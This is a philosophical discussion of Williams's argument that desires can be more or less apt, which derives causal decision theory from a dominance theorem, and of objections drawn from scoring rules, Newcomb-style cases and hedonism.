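Suppose a second bet on the same coin costs $1 and pays $6 on tails. Ruth wants each bet as much as a sure gain of $4, so her desires are (4, 4). If the coin lands heads, the actual values are (5, −1), and her inaptness is (4 − 5)² + (4 + 1)² = 26. If it lands tails, the actual values swap and her inaptness is again 26. With desires of (2, 2), her inaptness would have been 9 + 9 = 18 in either case. She can therefore work out before the toss that (2, 2) would be closer to actual value than her own desires. In Williams's terms, (2, 2) *aptness-dominates* (4, 4).

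Ruth's desires for the two bets are flawed because they add up to 8, while the bets' actual values always add up to 4. Together the bets cost $2 and pay $6, so anyone who takes both gains $4 whatever happens.

Tom's credences in rain and no rain had the same fault, since they added up to more than 1 and another pair was closer to the truth in every case. The theorem about credences comes from a more general result of de Finetti's, which applies to any numerical targets and not only to truth values of 1 and 0. Williams uses it to derive a formula for rational desire, assuming that there are only finitely many worlds and propositions:

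1. For each possible world, list the actual values that the propositions have there. For the two bets, the lists are (5, −1) and (−1, 5).
2. By de Finetti's result, a set of desires avoids dominance only if it is a weighted average of these lists, with the same weights for every proposition. The weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. If λ<sub>w</sub> is the weight for world *w*, then u(p), the strength of the desire that *p*, is Σ λ<sub>w</sub> × v<sub>p</sub>(w).
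3. Suppose that each weight is the person's credence in that world. Then u(p) = Σ c(w) × v<sub>p</sub>(w), which is the expected actual value of *p*.
4. Group together the worlds in which the same thing would have happened if *p* had been true. With p □→ w standing for "if *p* were true, *w* would obtain", the formula becomes u(p) = Σ c(p □→ w) × M(w).
5. Now take a proposition that is true in only one world, *w*. If it were true, *w* would obtain, so its actual value is M(w) in every case, and any other degree of desire for it would be dominated. We can therefore replace M(w) with u(w).

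The result is:

u(p) = Σ c(p □→ w) × u(w)

This is the basic formula of one version of causal decision theory, which Robert Stalnaker suggested and Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed. It requires a person to want something in proportion to the value of the outcomes it might bring about, with each outcome weighted by her credence that it would bring that outcome about. Ruth's desires of (2, 2) fit the formula if her credence in heads is 0.5. If her credence is 0.7, the formula requires desires of (3.2, 0.8).

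The argument assumes that actual values stay fixed when it compares sets of desires, but a desire can affect what its object is worth. Suppose a bookmaker can tell how much Ruth wants each bet, and will pay her $4 for each one if and only if she wants each of them to degree 4. Desires of (4, 4) would then be perfectly apt. Williams needs to assess Ruth's desires against the facts as they stand and ignore what the desires bring about, much as Konek and Levinstein did with Emily's beliefs about the children.

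### Are the weights the person's credences?

Step 3 does not follow from the dominance argument. De Finetti's result guarantees only that *some* set of weights fits an undominated set of desires. Suppose Ruth's credence in a dry Saturday is 0.8, but she wants the picnic only to degree 4 and so prefers an afternoon at home, which she wants to degree 5. She is incoherent, since the picnic's expected utility is 8. But no alternative dominates her desires, because they are the ones that someone with a credence of 0.4 in a dry day ought to have.

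Williams fills the gap with a claim about what credences are, not about how anyone ought to reason. A state counts as a credence only if it plays a certain role in a person's psychology. In someone who is fully coherent, the weights play that role in her practical reasoning, so they are her credences.

The claim makes it hard to describe Ruth. If the weights behind her desires are her credences, she has a credence of 0.4 in a dry day, and her beliefs and desires do not conflict. But credences do more than weight desires. Ruth may respond to the forecast, leave her umbrella at home and tell her friends that it will probably be dry, all of which fits a credence of 0.8. Failing to want the means to one's ends, while believing that they would work, is the fault that the argument was supposed to explain. Williams's claim explains why a fully coherent person does not have this fault, but the dominance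 argument does not show that Ruth has it.

His second argument does count against Ruth. It scores credences and desires together by adding inaccuracy to inaptness. With credences of 0.8 and 0.2 in a dry and a wet day, and desires of 4 and 5 for the picnic and home, her total is 36.08 if the day is dry and 17.28 if it is wet. Credences of 0.41 and 0.59, with desires of 4.1 and 5, would give lower totals in both cases, about 35.51 and 17.15, so this combination dominates hers. The same theorem shows that the only undominated combinations are those in which the weights equal the credences.

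But almost all the change in this improvement is in what Ruth *believes*. She would give up her well-supported credence about the weather to make it fit her lukewarm desire for a picnic. The result also depends on the unit of utility. If we divide all the utilities by 100, so that a dry picnic is worth 0.1, one combination that dominates hers has a credence of 0.798 in a dry day and a desire for the picnic equivalent to 7.98 on the old scale. Almost all the change is then in her desire.

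Williams recognizes that inaptness scores depend on the choice of unit. If someone wants water, beer and wine to degrees 1, 5 and 10, and their actual values are 2, 4 and 8, the total inaptness is 6. If we multiply all six numbers by 10, it becomes 600, although nothing about the person has changed. This doesn't matter when we compare desires only with other desires, because all their scores grow by the same factor. But if we add inaccuracy to inaptness, we can make either one count for as much as we like by changing the unit.

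The combined score makes sense only if there are facts about how differences in credence compare with differences in desire. Williams finds such comparisons easy to make by introspection. The difference between his credence that a coin will land heads 1,000 times in a row and his credence that it will land heads 1,001 times in a row seems to him much smaller than the difference between his desire for health and riches and his desire for a poke in the eye with a stick. He thinks the best reason to doubt these comparisons is that they play no part in explaining what people do. That reason presupposes functionalism, the view that what makes something a belief or desire is the job it does, and if functionalism is true, he can rely on his claim about weights. He concludes that one of the two arguments works whether or not functionalism is true.

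This seems too quick. A functionalist can hold that responding to evidence is as much a credence's function as guiding desire. Ruth's credence can then be 0.8 while the weights behind her desires are 0.4 and 0.6. The comparison with a poke in the eye also doesn't settle how much a difference of 0.1 in credence should count against a difference of one dollar's worth of desire, and even a correct exchange rate might favour changing Ruth's credence. Williams can reply that dominance shows only that Ruth's combination of credence and desires is defective, not which combination should replace it. But then her evidence about the weather must determine the choice.

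### Why square the distance?

If the errors are added without squaring them, the argument against Ruth's bets fails. Desires of (4, 4) are off by 1 and 5, and desires of (2, 2) are off by 3 and 3, so both are off by a total of 6. No other pair does better than (4, 4) both when the coin lands heads and when it lands tails.

Williams sketches a case for squared distance that begins with three conditions on a measure of aptness. The inaptness of a whole set of desires should be the sum of the inaptness of each. Small changes in a desire should not make its score jump. Finally, if someone has decided to want every item on a list to the same degree, the best degree should be the average of the items' actual values, a condition he calls the Calibration Test. Together with some technical assumptions, these conditions lead to a family of measures called *Bregman divergences*, which includes squared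 distance. Every measure in the family supports the dominance argument, so the argument would still hold if another measure in the family turned out to be the right one.

The argument relies heavily on the Calibration Test, which is not obviously true. Suppose that one of 100 raffle tickets wins $100 and the rest win nothing. Their average actual value is $1, so according to the test, someone who has to want all the tickets equally should want each to degree 1. But that desire is wrong about every ticket, while a desire of 0 is exactly right about 99 of them and badly wrong about one. Anyone who thinks that being exactly right usually matters more than avoiding one large error will prefer 0, and measuring inaccuracy by unsquared distance also favors 0. A person who wanted the tickets to degree 0 would see no reason to pay even a penny for one. That seems foolish, but it does so because we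 already think that she should be guided by expected value.

The measure also excludes some forms of caution. Lara Buchak defends a theory of rational choice that allows people to give extra weight to bad outcomes. Suppose Ruth thinks heads and tails equally likely but dislikes risk, and so wants each bet only as much as a sure gain of 50 cents. Desires of (0.5, 0.5) have an inaptness of 22.5 however the coin lands, so (2, 2) dominates them. Williams notes that his results rule out Buchak's theory. Her defenders can answer that a desire for a risky bet should reflect the risk as well as the bet's average value, and that they therefore have no reason to accept a measure that rewards averages.

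Williams also looks for practical benefits. If two options differ in actual value by 6, anyone whose desires are each less than 3 away from the right figure will choose the better option. He supports squaring the gaps by considering how much you would expect to lose by letting someone else choose for you. Suppose Ruth wants the heads bet as much as a sure $2, and a friend who otherwise shares her desires wants it as much as a sure $3. The friend will choose for her between the bet and a sure sum, and Ruth thinks all sums equally likely. The friend will choose against her wishes only if the sum is between $2 and $3, and the loss will then average 50 cents. If the friend wants the bet as much as a sure $4, the friend is twice as likely to choose against her wishes and the average loss doubles too, so the expected loss is four times as high, growing with the square of the gap between their desires.

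This result depends on treating all sums as equally likely. Other probabilities lead to other Bregman divergences, and Williams finds it unclear how to extend the calculation to someone whose desires diverge on several things at once. He does not claim that this would convince a sceptic who doubts that desires have any standard. He believes in aptness largely because it would explain why people should want the means to their ends. That is a reasonable way to support a theory, but the sceptic could reply that expected utility explains the same requirement without such a standard.

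### When nothing settles what would have happened

Suppose Ruth turns down the heads bet and nobody ever tosses the coin. There may be no fact about whether it would have landed heads. In that case, it seems that the actual value of taking the bet was neither definitely 5 nor definitely −1, so her desire has no definite target. Truth values raise fewer such problems, since a credence about how a tossed coin lands has a truth value to match.

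The definition of actual value assumes that for every proposition, exactly one world would have obtained if the proposition had been true. Williams mentions several ways to keep or replace this assumption. One is to say that the bet's actual value is either 5 or −1, but it is indeterminate which, and a person can divide her credence between the two. On another, statements about what would have happened can be partly true. If "the coin would have landed heads" is true to degree 0.5, the bet's actual value is (0.5 × 5) + (0.5 × −1) = 2, and the derivation still leads to the formula of causal decision theory. The derivation then also requires the thesis, which Williams has argued for elsewhere, that a rational credence in a statement is the expected degree to which it is true.

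A third way is to weight the possible outcomes by their objective chances. This also gives the bet on the untossed coin an actual value of 2, and it leads to Brian Skyrms's version of causal decision theory. Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, consider a similar extension for options that nobody chooses, but they are unsure whether this broader notion could still explain why actual value matters to rational choice.

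Chances also help with the devil's game, in which playing for an extra Smartie carries a tiny risk of hell. Williams's dominance argument leads to the same formula that, on some theories of conditionals, left out this risk. Weighting by chances includes it, but the target that desires are measured against is then itself an average.

Broome goes further and holds that all value is expected value. Even Ruth's gain of $5 then has only an expected value, since its worth depends on what she buys and whether she enjoys it. Williams avoids this by starting from complete worlds, which settle such questions. If Broome is right, whether Ruth's desire for the picnic was accurate depends on which probabilities we use. If they are objective chances, her desire can still be too strong or too weak. If they are her own credences, the picnic had a value of 8 on Friday, her desire matched it exactly, and the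 rain on Saturday shows only that she was wrong about the weather.

### Why evidential decision theory has no such target

According to *evidential decision theory*, people should choose the option with the highest desirability in Jeffrey's sense. Bacon proved that desirability is not the expected value of any quantity that, like actual value, does not depend on the person's credences.

Suppose, for example, that Ruth will stay at home only if it rains, and that a dry picnic has a value of 10 and a wet one 0. Her credence is 0.5 that she will stay at home in the rain, 0.4 that she will have a dry picnic and 0.1 that she will have a wet one. Given that she has a picnic, the chance that it is dry is 0.8, so the desirability of a picnic is 8. A target whose expected value is also 8 should be 10 if she has a dry picnic and 0 if she has a wet one, which contributes 0.4 × 10 = 4. The other 4 must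 come from the possibility that she stays at home, which has a credence of 0.5, so the target there must be 8. But if her credences in a dry and a wet picnic were 0.25 each, the desirability of a picnic would be 5, and the target at home would also have to be 5. The target at home therefore changes with her credences, although nothing else about that possibility has changed.

By Bacon's definition, a picnic would have been worth 0 in the possibility where she stays at home, because it is raining in that possibility. The expected actual value of a picnic is therefore 4 with her original credences. Its desirability is higher because learning that she is having a picnic would be evidence that the day is dry.

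Spencer and Wells describe the difference between causal and evidential decision theory in a way that leaves more room for the evidential theory. As long as every option has an actual value, both theories use expectations of that value. The causal theory weights the possibilities by the person's credences, and the evidential theory weights them by her credences given that she takes the option. An evidential theorist can agree with a causal theorist about what a picnic would be worth in each possibility. But she uses different weights for different options, and de Finetti's result requires the same weights for every option.

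This makes her desires in Newcomb's problem easy to dominate. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, the desirability of taking only the closed box is 990, in thousands of dollars, and the desirability of taking both is 11. The actual values are 1,000 and 1,001 if the million is there, and 0 and 1 if it is not. Either way, the inaptness of (990, 11) is 980,200. Causal decision theory requires desires of (500, 501) from someone who thinks the million is equally likely to be there or not, and the inaptness of these is only 500,000 in both cases.

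An evidential theorist need not accept this as a refutation, because the target was defined by what each choice would *cause*. Williams points out that one can run the same argument with ordinary "if" statements about what is so. Suppose that if you take one box, it contains the million, and if you take both, the closed box is empty. The targets are then 1,000 and 1. If the predictor is wrong whichever you do, they are 0 and 1,001. Averaging these pairs with weights of 0.99 and 0.01 gives exactly 990 and 11, so the evidential theorist's desires are undominated on this measure. The theory this supports is not quite Jeffrey's, but it can agree with his in such cases. We therefore cannot use the dominance argument to choose between causal and evidential theories, since its result depends on which target we choose at the start.

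She could also score a desire that *p* only when *p* comes true. Given that Ruth has a picnic, a desire of 8 has the lowest expected squared distance from its actual value, and 8 is the picnic's desirability on Jeffrey's theory. But this method leaves out desires for things that never happen. If someone turns down a job she would have loved, her lack of interest in it would never count as a mistake.

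### Knowing which option is best

Ahmed and Spencer (2019), in *Objective Value Is Always Newcombizable*, argue that evidential decision theory is incompatible with options having objective values. An option's objective value depends on the facts and not on what the person believes about them, though it may depend on what she cares about. They assume that if options have such values, a person who is certain which option has the highest may always rationally choose it, but evidential decision theory sometimes forbids that choice.

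In *One-boxing and objective consequentialism*, Schwarz presents a simple case of this kind. An agent wants only what is morally best and faces a Newcomb problem in which the boxes contain units of moral value instead of money. She does not know whether the closed box is full, but she knows that taking both boxes would lead to the better outcome either way. Evidential decision theory still implies that taking both would be irrational. The conflict depends on her not knowing *how* good each option is. If she knew exactly what each would bring about, causal and evidential decision theory would plausibly agree.

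*Objective Value is Always Newcombizable* rejects the argument from Newcomb's problem itself, along with an argument from the idea that people should maximize expected value. It defends a more general argument that, roughly, whatever objective values options are supposed to have, evidential decision theory will forbid what the person is certain is best in some case like Newcomb's. One author is inclined to give up objective values, and the other to give up evidential decision theory. Giving up objective values would also deprive Williams of his target, at least for desires to choose one option rather than another.

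The premise has to be about certainty rather than knowledge. In *It Can Be Irrational to Knowingly Choose the Best*, Gallow describes Casey, who must choose between two envelopes. Casey's fairy godmother has predicted his choice, and he is certain she was right. If she predicted the first envelope, she put $1 in it and left the second empty. If she predicted the second, she put $100 in it, in one version of the case, and left the first empty. Casey is 99 per cent sure he will take the first envelope, and Gallow thinks this can be enough for him to *know* that he will. If so, he also knows that the first envelope contains more money. But its expected value is 0.99 × $1 = $0.99, and the second's is 0.01 × $100 = $1, so causal decision theory requires him to take the second.

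Gallow concludes that it can be irrational to choose what one knows to be best, just as it can be rational to buy insurance one knows one will not need. He accepts that causal decision theory would not require Casey to take the second envelope if he were certain of taking the first, so the case does not refute Ahmed and Spencer's premise. Casey's desires of 0.99 and 1 are undominated and fit his credences perfectly, but they rank the envelopes in an order he knows to be wrong. So a measure of aptness that rewards closeness to actual value on average does not always reward ranking the options correctly.

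Spencer and Wells present a case that is more awkward for Williams, because they agree with causal decision theorists that you should take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. An envelope contains $40, and two closed boxes contain $100 between them. You may take one box or the envelope. A reliable predictor who wants to frustrate you has put all $100 in one box if she predicted you would take the other, and $50 in each if she predicted you would take the envelope. Spencer and Wells hold that you are rationally required to take the envelope, because whichever box you take will almost certainly be empty.

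The actual values of the two boxes always add up to 100, so undominated desires for the boxes must too. The desire for at least one box must then be 50 or more, which is stronger than the desire of 40 for the envelope. The desires (50, 50, 40) dominate those of someone who wants each box to degree 30 and so takes the envelope. Williams assumes that instrumental desires guide choice, so he has to say that this person should want a box more and take it. Many causal decision theorists would accept that. Someone who is confident that the envelope is the right choice has a reason to think that the most apt desires are not always the best to act on.

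### What sets the standard

In Williams's theory, the person's own intrinsic desires set the standard. He sees no problem in this and compares it with taste. Whether coriander is tasty may vary from person to person, but someone who has never tried it can still be wrong about whether it is tasty for *her*, and her credence can be closer to or further from the truth. In the same way, Ruth can be wrong about how much a picnic is worth given her own intrinsic desires. Desires for means can therefore be open to error without the theory assuming any value that holds for everyone.

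This measure does not show that intrinsic desires can be wrong. If Hume's man could avoid a scratch to his finger by pressing a button that ends the world, his desire to press it could be perfectly apt. The desire might be inapt if he were mistaken about what the button does, but not because he cares too much about his finger.

The theory also assumes that instrumental desires should come to match intrinsic ones, rather than the reverse. As with credences, squared distance does not determine which should match the other. If Ruth, standing under a dripping tree, develops a taste for wet picnics and now values them at 8, her old desire of 8 was perfectly apt relative to her new sensibility. It is natural to judge the instrumental desire by the intrinsic one because she wants the picnic as a means to a pleasant afternoon.

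Someone who believes in objective standards for desire can replace M with a scale that is the same for everyone. Williams's example is hedonism, on which a world's goodness depends only on the pleasure and pain in it. The mathematics is unchanged, and the desires that avoid dominance are now those that fit the expected balance of pleasure over pain. But the result is no longer a requirement of coherence. By step 5, a person's desires for complete worlds must match the hedonist's scale, so anyone who cares about something besides pleasure has dominated desires, however well her means fit her ends.

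Hume's man would then be wrong about two complete worlds, because he prefers the one that ends with his finger unharmed to the one that continues with his finger scratched. The second presumably contains far more pleasure, and no change of unit could correct his preference, because he ranks the two in the wrong order. For people who rank them correctly, hedonists would also have to say how strong a desire each unit of pleasure deserves. Williams's own version does not require this.

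The theorem does not support hedonism. If we replaced the hedonist's scale with one that rates worlds as better the more pain they contain, the same proof would show that kind people have dominated desires.
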